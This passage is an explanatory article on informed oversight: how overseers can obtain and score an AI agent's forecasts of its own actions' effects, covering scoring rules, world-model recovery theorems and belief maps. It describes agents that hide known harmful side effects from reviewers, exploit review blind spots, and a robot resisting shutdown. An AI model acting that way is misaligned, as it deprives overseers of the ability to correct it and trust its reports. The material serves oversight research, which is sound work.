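# Asking an AI agent to predict the effects of its own actions

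## Why an overseer would ask the agent what its action will do

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in some environment, such as a program that edits code and runs commands on a company's servers. Its overseer is the person or system that approves, rejects or scores those actions. Overseers usually have to decide before an action's effects show, and some effects go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. But the agent may have worked out something about the effects when it chose the action. A self-forecast is an agent's prediction of what its proposed action will cause. AI safety researchers study how to obtain self-forecasts and when to believe them.

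Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a scoring process gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, in practice a large neural network. For some tasks a short program can compute the reward, such as one point for winning a game and none for losing. For most work that people want done, no such program exists, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement of the action. That judgement has to include a guess about the future, because developers cannot wait years during training to see how each action turns out.

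### The informed oversight problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the central difficulty in *The informed oversight problem* (2016). Agent A takes an action and overseer B scores it, but A may know something about the action that B does not. In his example of plagiarism, B asks for an original work of art and wants to reward originality. A may have composed the piece from scratch or copied an obscure painting that B has never seen, and B may judge both equally original. If A fetched the painting from a database, B can read the log, but if A's network absorbed it during training, there is no log. A copy that B cannot detect then scores as high as an original, and may take less work.

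jessicat, in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry of March 2016, wrote out the condition for success more formally. Let U(y) be how good an action y really is by B's own standards, and B(y) the score that B gives it. The scoring works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict where B's scores are too high or too low. In that case the action that A expects to score best is also the one that A expects to be best. B can fall short of this even when B is the smarter of the two, because A may have thoughts on the way to y that never occur to B. In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku grid that has many possible solutions and hands over only a few of the filled squares. B wants squares that belong to some full solution. B can solve the grid too, but most of the solutions it finds will disagree with A's squares, so it cannot tell a good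 answer from a bad one.

In the Sudoku case, A can give B the full solution and B can reward A for it, as an unsigned commenter pointed out under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry on another wiki. Another of jessicat's examples is harder. B wants pictures of cats that carry no secretly encoded message. A could prove that a picture contains a message by pointing it out, but no short proof shows that a picture contains none, so the only available proof would count against A's own work. The commenter asked how to elicit such negative arguments. A forecast of harmful side effects is also a negative argument, and an agent whose reward comes from approval has no obvious incentive to volunteer one.

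### A speed-up that stops the backups

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to speed up its web service. The agent proposes a change to eleven files. One edited line removes a nightly job, the database backup, from the server's schedule because it competes with customers' requests for the disk. A reviewer reads the change, runs the tests and finds that pages load 40 per cent faster. All the tests pass, but none of them covers backups. Nothing breaks until a disk fails six months later, and the team finds that its newest copy of the database is half a year old.

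A mistake like this could be bad luck if a colleague had written a single change, but it becomes more likely when an agent searches over many. In *Adequate oversight*, an essay from the same period, Christiano argued that an agent which compares many possible actions will tend to pick ones it knows more about than the overseer does. Suppose the coding agent drafts 1,000 changes, and the reviewer would misjudge only ten of them. A draft picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of the ten. But suppose those ten are also the fastest, because each drops some work that the reviewer did not know the server was doing. An agent that submits its fastest draft will then always submit one of the ten, so the reviewer will misjudge every submitted draft despite judging 99 per cent of all drafts correctly.

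Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make the corresponding argument about agents that do AI safety research. Training on human approval selects for work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue for this effect but do not measure it. It can arise without any ill will from the agent if the score is flawed and the agent is optimised against it enough.

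*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss defects in a coding agent's work. Its 36 participants each used an agent on six small Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the visible checks, although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants repaired 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The tasks were single functions and most participants were intermediate programmers (the seven advanced ones repaired 57 per cent), so the rates are weak evidence about professional review of a large system. In another kind of task, where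 the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem, participants readily saw that the code was faulty, and this contrast carries over better than the rates do. People who can act on a warning often do not look for problems without one, and an agent's forecast of its own action could supply that warning.

If an overseer instead refused every action it did not fully understand, it would approve very little and lose most of what a capable agent has to offer. There is no clean line between understood actions and the rest, because any sizable change has some consequences that the overseer can trace and others that nobody has thought about. Some of the most useful actions also work for reasons that are hard to discover.

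Asking takes less work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the name "informed oversight" for the principle that an overseer should know everything the AI system knew when it produced its output, and should endorse the output only in light of that knowledge. In its example, which is similar to the backup case, a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer asks it to describe the main ones, and the system either answers honestly or decides to hide them.

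### What counts as a self-forecast

The coding agent could make two kinds of forecast about its change. A success forecast is about the task, such as "with 95 per cent probability, pages will load at least 30 per cent faster." An effect forecast is about whatever else the action will change, such as "with 97 per cent probability, no new backup will appear tomorrow." Even a correct success forecast would not help an overseer predict what will happen to the backups.

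Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define a success forecast as the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed at a task, given the information available when someone asks. In their experiments, the forecaster was a separate agent running the same model as the acting agent, with its own instructions and sometimes different information. It made some forecasts before any code existed and others after seeing the finished change.

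Agents also make other statements that can be mistaken for self-forecasts. "I removed the job because it competed for the disk" explains the agent's reasons. It may be true, but a reviewer could read it without learning that the job was the backup. "I will not touch the payment code" predicts the agent's own behaviour but not its effects. "I took one job off the timetable and load times fell" reports what has already happened. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes a way to sort such reports. A summary is cybernetic if it serves only to secure approval, and epistemic if it updates the supervisor's understanding of what the agent did and why. One can sort forecasts the same way, but a forecast has two advantages over a report: the overseer receives it while they can still refuse the action, and can later check it against what happens.

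### Scoring a forecast

If the agent attaches a probability to each forecast, someone can later compare the forecasts with what happened and measure their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 80 per cent should occur about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

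A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell successes from failures, and the reverse is also possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model that always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The model is perfectly calibrated but tells the listener nothing about any particular case. If an agent will complete four of ten coding tasks and states 40 per cent for each, it is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead states 90 per cent for the four it will complete and 80 per cent for the six it will fail, it is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1, and an overseer who had learned this pattern could tell every success from every failure.

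Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to repair. Kaddour and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex to estimate the probability of success on 100 software tasks after the work was done. The estimates averaged 73 per cent, but the true success rate was 35 per cent. Fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

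The Brier score reflects both properties in one number. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the forecast earns

1 − (c − Y)².

Some papers drop the "1 −" and treat (c − Y)² as a penalty, so lower values are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does this when testing the confidence that language models state in their answers. To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose the coding agent believes with probability 0.8 that its change will stop the backups, but can state any number as its confidence.

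| Stated probability | Score if backups stop | Score if they continue | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The honest 0.8 does best, and this holds for any belief. If the agent believes the event has probability p, its expected score is p(1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − p)(1 − c²), which rearranges to

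1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The stated number c appears only in the last term, which is zero exactly when c equals p. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this rule as strictly proper. Without the square, the rule would be 1 − |c − Y|, which is not proper. The same agent would then expect a score of 0.68 for stating 0.8 and 0.80 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

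The argument depends on p being fixed. A weather forecaster cannot change the chance of rain, but an agent that also chooses the action can change p, and then the guarantee fails.

Average scores reveal little about how well an agent predicts rare harms. If one change in 1,000 stops the backups, an agent that states 0.1 per cent for every change is calibrated, and an agent that always states zero scores, on average, only one millionth of a point lower per forecast. Both will have a Brier score of about 0.999 without ever having warned anyone. To judge forecasts of side effects, an overseer needs to look at what the agent predicted in the few cases where something went wrong.

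### Does the agent know, and will it say?

Researchers obtain self-forecasts in three main ways. They can add extra outputs (auxiliary prediction heads) to the agent's network and train them to predict future events while the rest of the network learns to act. They can ask the model questions in words, as Kaddour and colleagues did. Or they can compare the agent's stated predictions with its plans and the value it places on outcomes, and investigate further if they don't match.

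However the overseer gets the forecast, its value depends first on whether the agent knows what its action will do. The coding agent may have opened the script behind the nightly job, or it may have seen only a job number and a disk-usage figure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* classifies harm as a mistake when, for example, a system designs a new compound with no inkling of its destructive properties, and informed oversight does not address such mistakes. The paper counts as knowledge anything in the system that could in principle predict the harm, including a factor that the model cannot put into words but that researchers could detect in the network's internal activity with a separately trained detector. Latent knowledge is what a model's internal computation represents about the world, whether or not the model says so.

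An agent may also know about a side effect and not report it. If its training tied approval to good news, it may open the script, see the side effect, and still tell the reviewer that the change has none. An agent that never opened the script could sincerely make the same prediction.

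## Whether an agent has predictions to report

An overseer who asks a coding agent what its change will do assumes that the agent has a prediction to give. Some agents do, such as a chess program that computes the likely replies before it moves. Others go straight from what they observe to an action, without computing a future state. Whether these agents have predictions depends partly on what "prediction" means.

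### Four senses of "the agent's prediction"

Some agents contain an explicit model, a component that computes what would come next if the agent took a possible action in the current state. The agent plans by trying out actions in this component before it acts. If the coding agent simulated the load on the server's disk before choosing an edit, its prediction would be the simulator's output, and an overseer with access could read it. But even a very accurate simulator of disk load might have no variable for whether a backup exists, so its output could contain nothing about the effect that matters.

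Many agents learn value estimates instead, which predict the total reward that will follow an action. Suppose the coding agent's value estimate for removing the nightly job is 0.9. That could mean a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 1 or a certain result worth 0.9, and in general nobody can work back from value estimates to the events behind them. Losing backups lowers the estimate only if it reduced the agent's reward during training.

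An agent's actions can also reveal a prediction. Suppose the same agent has to run a risky database migration and waits for the nightly job to finish before starting. Waiting makes sense if the job produces the backup needed to undo a failed migration. An observer can infer that the agent's policy somehow connects the job with backups, even if no part of the network computes a forecast.

Finally, the agent can make a statement, such as "this change has no side effects." An agent that always waits for the job before a migration could still tell a reviewer that removing the job is harmless. The reviewer usually sees only the statement.

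The term "world model" does not clearly distinguish these senses. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers have used it for models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. This last use raises the question, which has a mathematical answer, of how much information about the consequences of actions a competent agent's choices must contain.

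### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that anyone who can query its policy can recover what it learned. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent sees the current state in full and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

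A goal here is an instruction to bring about certain states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form chains, and "or" can join several chains into one goal. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

The theorem concerns what the paper calls a bounded goal-conditioned agent. Such an agent takes a goal and the history so far and picks an action, and for every goal up to depth n it satisfies

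chance of success ≥ (1 − d) × the best chance that any policy could achieve.

Here d is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy reaches a hard goal only 2 per cent of the time, an agent that reaches it 1.8 per cent of the time has d = 0.1. The definition requires only competence and assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether it has consistent preferences.

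In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that restarting a test server leaves the backup job switched off with probability 0.3, and that the agent can always return the server to its starting state. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with action A, then restart the server ten times and find the job off at most k times. Or it can start with action B, then restart the server ten times and find the job off more than k times. The agent cannot influence how often the job ends up off, so the best it can do is choose the more likely option. For k = 2, the chances are 38 per cent for A and 62 per cent for B, so the best agent starts with B. For k = 3, the chance for A rises to 65 per cent, so it starts with A. The value of k at which it switches, here 3, is the median number of times the job would be off. The experimenter subtracts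 a half and divides by ten to get 0.25, an estimate of the true 0.3. More restarts give a more precise estimate.

A less competent agent makes the switching point less precise. With d = 0.5, the agent may sometimes pick the worse half if that half is at least 50% as likely as the other. In the example, the agent could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could fall between 0.15 and 0.35.

### How large the error can be

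Each restart in the bet adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so ten restarts make a goal of depth 21. Theorem 1 states that, for a transition whose true probability is P, the error of the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with d = 0.9, which has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, gives the same guarantee at depth 451 as an agent with d = 0.1 gives at depth 51. An agent that can pursue very long chains of sub-goals, even poorly, must have learned a good deal about the environment.

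The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the square root of their ratio is about 0.021. The permitted error is therefore about twice the probability. Results for other probabilities, with the same depth and failure rate, are below.

| True probability P | Largest error the theorem permits | Error as a multiple of P |
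|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |

Once the permitted error exceeds the probability P itself, an estimate of zero falls within it. For example, goals of depth 51 allow 25 restarts, and an event with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each time has about a 78 per cent chance of not occurring in any of the 25. A perfect agent therefore always bets on the smaller number of occurrences, and the procedure returns zero. An agent would make the same choices if it believed the event impossible or put its probability at 2.5 per cent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not have learned the unlikely transitions. Shrinking the permitted error for P = 0.01 to a tenth of P would take goals of depth 22,001. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for rare events, including the disasters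 an overseer may worry about.

### The experiment, and agents with short-term goals

Real agents are unlikely to meet the definition, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether the recovery still works on agents that don't meet it. They generated one random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in it, with ten agents for each amount. At every amount of training, the agents had no chance of reaching some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. A simplified version of the betting procedure recovered the probabilities anyway. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. For the most trained agents, deeper goals reduced the error only slightly, to 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600,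 presumably because the remaining error lay in what the agents had learned.

This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates uneven competence. It is weaker evidence about agents that have no explicit model, because every agent in the experiment learned a model from experience and planned with it. The procedure recovered each agent's model from its choices alone. The experiment does not include an agent that acts without planning, and one might doubt that such an agent has a model to recover.

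The paper's second theorem shows that the argument does not extend to myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their very next step must achieve. Nobody can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of a perfect myopic agent, because it needs to know only which action is best. If restarting the server and waiting were equally likely to clear a fault, a perfect agent could choose either, and its choice would not reveal whether the chance was 1 per cent or 99. So if developers restrict an agent to immediate goals, perhaps as a precaution, it may still be able to predict the effects of its actions, but its competence is not evidence that it can.

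### Hidden states and random choices

Two of the original assumptions fit software agents poorly, because these agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state of a system. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions but obtained a weaker result. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every bet always has at least half of the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about its predictions. The permitted error is also larger. For P = 0.01, 25 trials and d = 0.1, it is about 0.087, which is four times the earlier figure and nearly nine times the probability itself.

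Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough for agents that do not randomise. Each bet has only two chains, for example "the job is off after the next restart" and "the job stays on through the next s restarts." These bets show the difficulty with rare events. If the job has a 1 per cent chance of ending up off after a restart, a perfect agent prefers the run of successes until s reaches 459. If the chance is one in 1,000, it does so until s reaches 6,905. An agent has to distinguish such small chances from zero only if it is competent over runs of that length.

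The result extends to hidden states, even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. In the bets, the best policy after the opening move is to act at random until the right situation comes up. The agent can reach its goal without noticing, so long as it opened with the better bet. Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if taking longer carries a penalty, and that it does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes.

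A backup job can write "completed" in its log while producing a file that nobody can restore. If an agent's training rewards depend on the log, the agent can learn to keep the log perfectly clean without learning how often the files are usable. If an overseer then asks whether the database can be restored, the agent's answer may not be based on anything its training required it to learn.

### Testing the argument on the coding agent

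The chance that an edit stops the backups can be recovered only from an agent that is competent at goals whose success depends on whether the backups stop. An agent that has only worked on making pages load faster has never needed that competence, and it would make the same choices whether or not it connected the job with backups. A general assistant that also restores databases and plans migrations more plausibly has it. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, but those goals have to be about the transition in question.

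The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent loss. If a disk fails and the newest backup is six months old, no sequence of actions recovers the data written since, and the agent can't return to the start for another trial. A test server that engineers can restore from a snapshot would satisfy the assumption, but the theorem doesn't cover whether the agent's competence there carries over to the real server.

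It also does not cover changing environments. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can handle new goals in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. The coding agent might correctly predict that its edit will reduce both disk load and loading times without knowing whether one causes the other. That would be enough until the company moved its database to a separate disk. According to an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, agents that adapt to a wide enough range of such shifts must have learned a causal model, which is a stronger requirement.

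The theorem gives a sufficient condition for an agent to know its environment, so an agent that doesn't meet the condition may or may not have that knowledge. It may, for example, have learned an accurate model but planned badly with it. In that case, a detector trained on the network's internal activity could find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

Even if every premise held, the proof would not show that the part of the agent that answers questions has access to what an experimenter can recover from the policy. The experimenter in the example worked out the probability by offering the agent a series of bets and finding where its choice switched, and nothing in the proof implies that the agent makes this calculation for itself. A person can bet sensibly on horses for years without being able to state the odds their bets imply. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a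 model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows" in a deeper sense.

The recovered model also describes the environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it, because a competent agent's choices track the true probabilities. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own internal model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An overseer asking for a self-forecast wants that internal model, but this approach assumes that the agent has one and acts on it, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

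Betting is also impractical as a substitute for asking the agent. Even the small experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to test, and a company's server has far more. Some bets would also require the agent to aim for failed backups, and an agent that refuses such goals violates the assumption that it is competent.

There is some reason to expect a narrower gap between choosing actions and describing their effects in language models. Zhu points out that a single predictor can supply both a policy, by predicting the next action, and a forecast, by predicting what follows an action. People write about both actions and their consequences, including many accounts of what happened after someone deleted a scheduled job. An agent built on a model trained on such text has therefore had practice at putting consequences into words. But choosing an action and describing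 its effects are different predictions, learned partly from different passages, and skill at one does not ensure skill at the other. Whether a model can also draw on special access to its own workings is a separate question.

### Intended and foreseen effects

Even an agent that knows about the missing backups may not have acted because of them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proposed a test to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be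 destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

The same test separates the intended effect from the side effect in the backup case. Suppose the nightly job were certain not to run, whatever the agent submitted. The disk would be free without the edit and the agent could leave it out, so the agent intends that the job does not run. Now suppose the job ran but its output were always unreadable. It would still compete for the disk and the agent would still remove it, so the lack of a usable backup is a side effect. The job's absence counts as intended even though the agent wants it only as a means. Ward and colleagues deliberately include such instrumental goals, and one of their examples is a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off before it has delivered the coffee.

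Intention depends on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death. Similarly, an agent that removes job 14 without knowing that the job is the backup intends to stop job 14, but has not foreseen any effect on backups.

An overseer can sometimes test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches behaviour only when switching is strictly better. They apply the test to a game-playing agent that had learned on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to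 the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin.

The test is harder to interpret with language models, because a sentence that fixes an outcome can also change what the model believes or which goal it pursues. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 had not recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. These were single conversations that illustrate the method and its difficulties.

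The test cannot find side effects, because they play no part in the agent's reasons. An agent that foresees the missing backups and is indifferent to them acts just like one that never considered them. The overseer has to ask about foreseen effects separately, because the company loses its data whether or not the agent meant it to.

A reviewer can't tell from a list of foreseen effects how the agent will respond to a correction. Suppose an agent removes a backup job to free a disk, and predicts a 97 per cent chance that no new backup will appear tomorrow. If the reviewer puts the job back on the same disk, the agent has reason to remove it again or find another way to keep it from running. Moving the backups to a second disk would satisfy both the agent and the reviewer. An agent that wants no old copies of the database to exist could give the same forecast, but if the backups were moved,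 it would try to get rid of them there too.

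## Training the agent to predict effects alongside its actions

Inferring an agent's predictions from its choices takes a large number of bets. A developer can instead train the agent to forecast the effects of its actions from the start by adding an extra output, called an auxiliary prediction head, to its network.

In the coding agent, most of the network would form a shared body, which turns the task, the files and the logs into a long list of numbers. An action head converts this list into probabilities for possible edits. The developer adds a prediction head that takes the same list, together with the chosen edit, and outputs the probability that a new backup will exist the next morning. Training then repeats four steps:

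1. The agent proposes an edit, such as removing job 14.
2. The prediction head outputs a probability, say 0.9.
3. The training environment applies the edit, and a script checks whether a new backup appears.
4. The training algorithm compares the forecast with the result. If no backup appeared, the squared-error penalty is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and the algorithm adjusts the head to give a lower probability in similar cases. Separately, it uses the reward for page speed to adjust the action head.

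The developer only needs a script that detects a missing backup, and nobody has to judge whether that is good or bad. But someone has to think of backups before training begins.

Researchers developed outputs like these for purposes other than oversight. In 1993 Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which records how often an agent can expect to visit each state if it keeps behaving as it does now, with earlier visits counting for more. An agent can use these frequencies to quickly update its value estimates when the rewards change. In 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues extended the idea to any signal an agent can measure, such as a robot's sensor reading, and called the resulting predictions general value functions. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues gave game-playing agents auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the next reward, so that the layers shared by all the tasks would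 learn useful features sooner. This method did not require anyone to read the predictions, as an overseer would need to.

### Why finished value estimates are not enough

It would be simpler to leave training alone and work out afterwards what the agent expected. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this is impossible for agents that learn only value estimates. Their main case is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow, and it usually picks the action with the highest number. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward r that it just received plus its best estimate for the next state s′:

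Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

According to their Theorem 1, no method can recover the expected outcomes afterwards in any environment that has more than one optimal policy. The proof uses a small example. From the starting state, one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state, and neither gives a reward. In the upper state, the agent can choose between rewards of 2 and 1. In the lower state it has the same choice, with the two actions swapped. Both first actions are therefore worth 2, and an observer who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which of the two states the agent expects to reach.

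The example supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem's wording suggests. An observer who had the agent's whole table and knew where each action leads could start at the upper state and follow the highest-valued actions to see what the agent would do. But the value estimates don't contain that knowledge of the environment. This simulation would also show what will happen, which may differ from what the agent's training led it to expect.

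Theorem 1 is compatible with the result of Richens and colleagues, who proved that a sufficiently competent agent's choices reveal how its environment works, because the two results assume different evidence. Theorem 1 assumes a single fixed reward, so each action has one value, and many different futures can add up to the same value. In Richens and colleagues' proof, the experimenter keeps changing the goal. If the goal were to pass through the upper state, the two opening moves in the example would no longer tie, and the agent's choice would show that it knows which move leads there. A coding agent that has only learned to speed up pages cannot respond to new goals in this way. Richens and colleagues also recover the probabilities of single steps, while Yau and colleagues want to recover the whole course of events that the agent expects, including its own later actions.

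### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected events while the agent learns. For each state and action, the agent keeps a second table, the belief map H(s, a). It has an entry for every state-action pair, giving the number of times the agent expects to be in that state and take that action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates Q, it also updates H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ].

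Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state. The update has the same form as the one for Q, except that it adds 1(s, a) instead of the reward. The resulting map resembles Dayan's successor representation, but Yau and colleagues match its updates to those of Q so that it always agrees with the values the agent has learned.

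They prove this agreement as Theorem 2. Suppose both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Let R be the reward map, which lists the reward for every state-action pair. Then at every point in training, multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the matching reward and summing the results gives exactly Q(s, a). Both sides start at zero, and each update replaces the same fraction α of the old value and the old map, so if the two agreed before the update, they agree after it.

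Suppose the coding agent can either remove the nightly job or compress the site's images. Each edit makes pages fast nine times out of ten, and the agent earns 1 for fast pages and 0 for slow ones. With no discounting, the finished belief maps would contain these entries:

| What follows the edit | Reward | Remove the job | Compress the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pages, new backup | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
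| Slow pages, new backup | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fast pages, no new backup | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Slow pages, no new backup | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying each column by the rewards gives 0.9 for both edits, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and a reviewer who sees only the values cannot tell them apart. The belief maps show that one edit stops the backups, but only because the agent's states distinguish a server with a new backup from one without. If the states recorded only page speed, the two columns would be identical.

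Theorem 2 guarantees that the belief map matches what the agent learned, but what the agent learned may be false. If a second copy of the backup job ran on the training server, removing job 14 there would never have stopped the backups. The belief map would then show new backups after the edit, exactly matching the agent's values. On the real server, which has no second copy, the company would lose its data.

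The match is also exact only if both tables start at zero. Developers sometimes start Q high to encourage exploration. If an estimate starts at 1 and the map at zero, about 35 per cent of the starting value remains in the estimate after ten updates with α = 0.1, and no expected events in the map account for it. This remainder shrinks with further training. Deep networks start from random weights, so the guarantee does not apply to them, although Yau and colleagues found the maps informative there too. They warn that after an accident, a faulty map could lead investigators to attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

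### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps in three small games and checked numerically that the identity held. After an agent had trained on 500,000 hands of blackjack, its map for taking another card when it held 10 against a dealer's 7 peaked at 20, because tens and face cards all count as 10. The maps also helped explain why an agent trained on a small, fixed set of stored hands stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Playing the game forward from the same position would have given the true odds, which would not have explained the agent's caution.

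In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues grouped the possible positions and speeds into 162 states. The belief map disagreed with simulation even for a well-trained agent. The game's physics has no randomness, so every simulation from the same start produced the same path. But the agent saw only which coarse state it was in, so its map spread over the many paths that could start from there. An overseer who wants to know what will happen should run the simulation, if one exists. The map is more useful for finding out which situations the agent could tell apart when it chose an action.

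In the taxi game, the agent collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. At the start of a trip, the map showed several possible routes on top of each other, which narrowed to one as the trip went on. Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the two best actions in one state and found two different routes of equal value, the kind of tie in Theorem 1. The same comparison in another state showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

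Yau and colleagues judged these belief maps by looking at them, and did not measure whether people who saw a map were better at catching a bad action. Size is another problem. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so the value table has 3,000 entries, but a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or nine million. They suggest mapping a small set of human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. For a server, one concept could be "a usable backup exists". An overseer would then learn only about the concepts someone had listed.

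### Choosing the action through the predictions

A belief map has no influence on the agent's choices, so errors in the map don't hurt its performance. In some other designs, the agent uses its predictions to choose actions. In 2017 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom by predicting how each possible action would change measurements such as its health and ammunition over several future intervals. The agent took the action with the best predicted changes, weighted by how much each measurement mattered. In 2021 Zhengxian Lin and colleagues used a similar idea, which they called embedded self-predictions. Their agent computes its value estimates from its predictions of chosen features, so differences in those predictions can explain why it prefers one action to another.

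An overseer of such an agent can read the forecasts that produced its choice, but this helps less with side effects than it seems to. If the coding agent predicts loading time and the age of the newest backup, and chooses by a weighted sum, a weight of zero on backup age means that prediction has no effect on the choice, just like a belief map. With any other weight, the developer has already made backups part of the agent's objective, so a missing backup is no longer an unnoticed side effect. Developers also have to train the predictions only on measured outcomes, because if the reward can adjust them too, the number labelled "backup age" may drift towards whatever value leads to high-scoring actions.

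The order in which a model makes its predictions matters as well. Zhu points out that one can split the joint probability of the next action and the next observation in two ways:

P(action) × P(observation given action) = P(observation) × P(action given observation),

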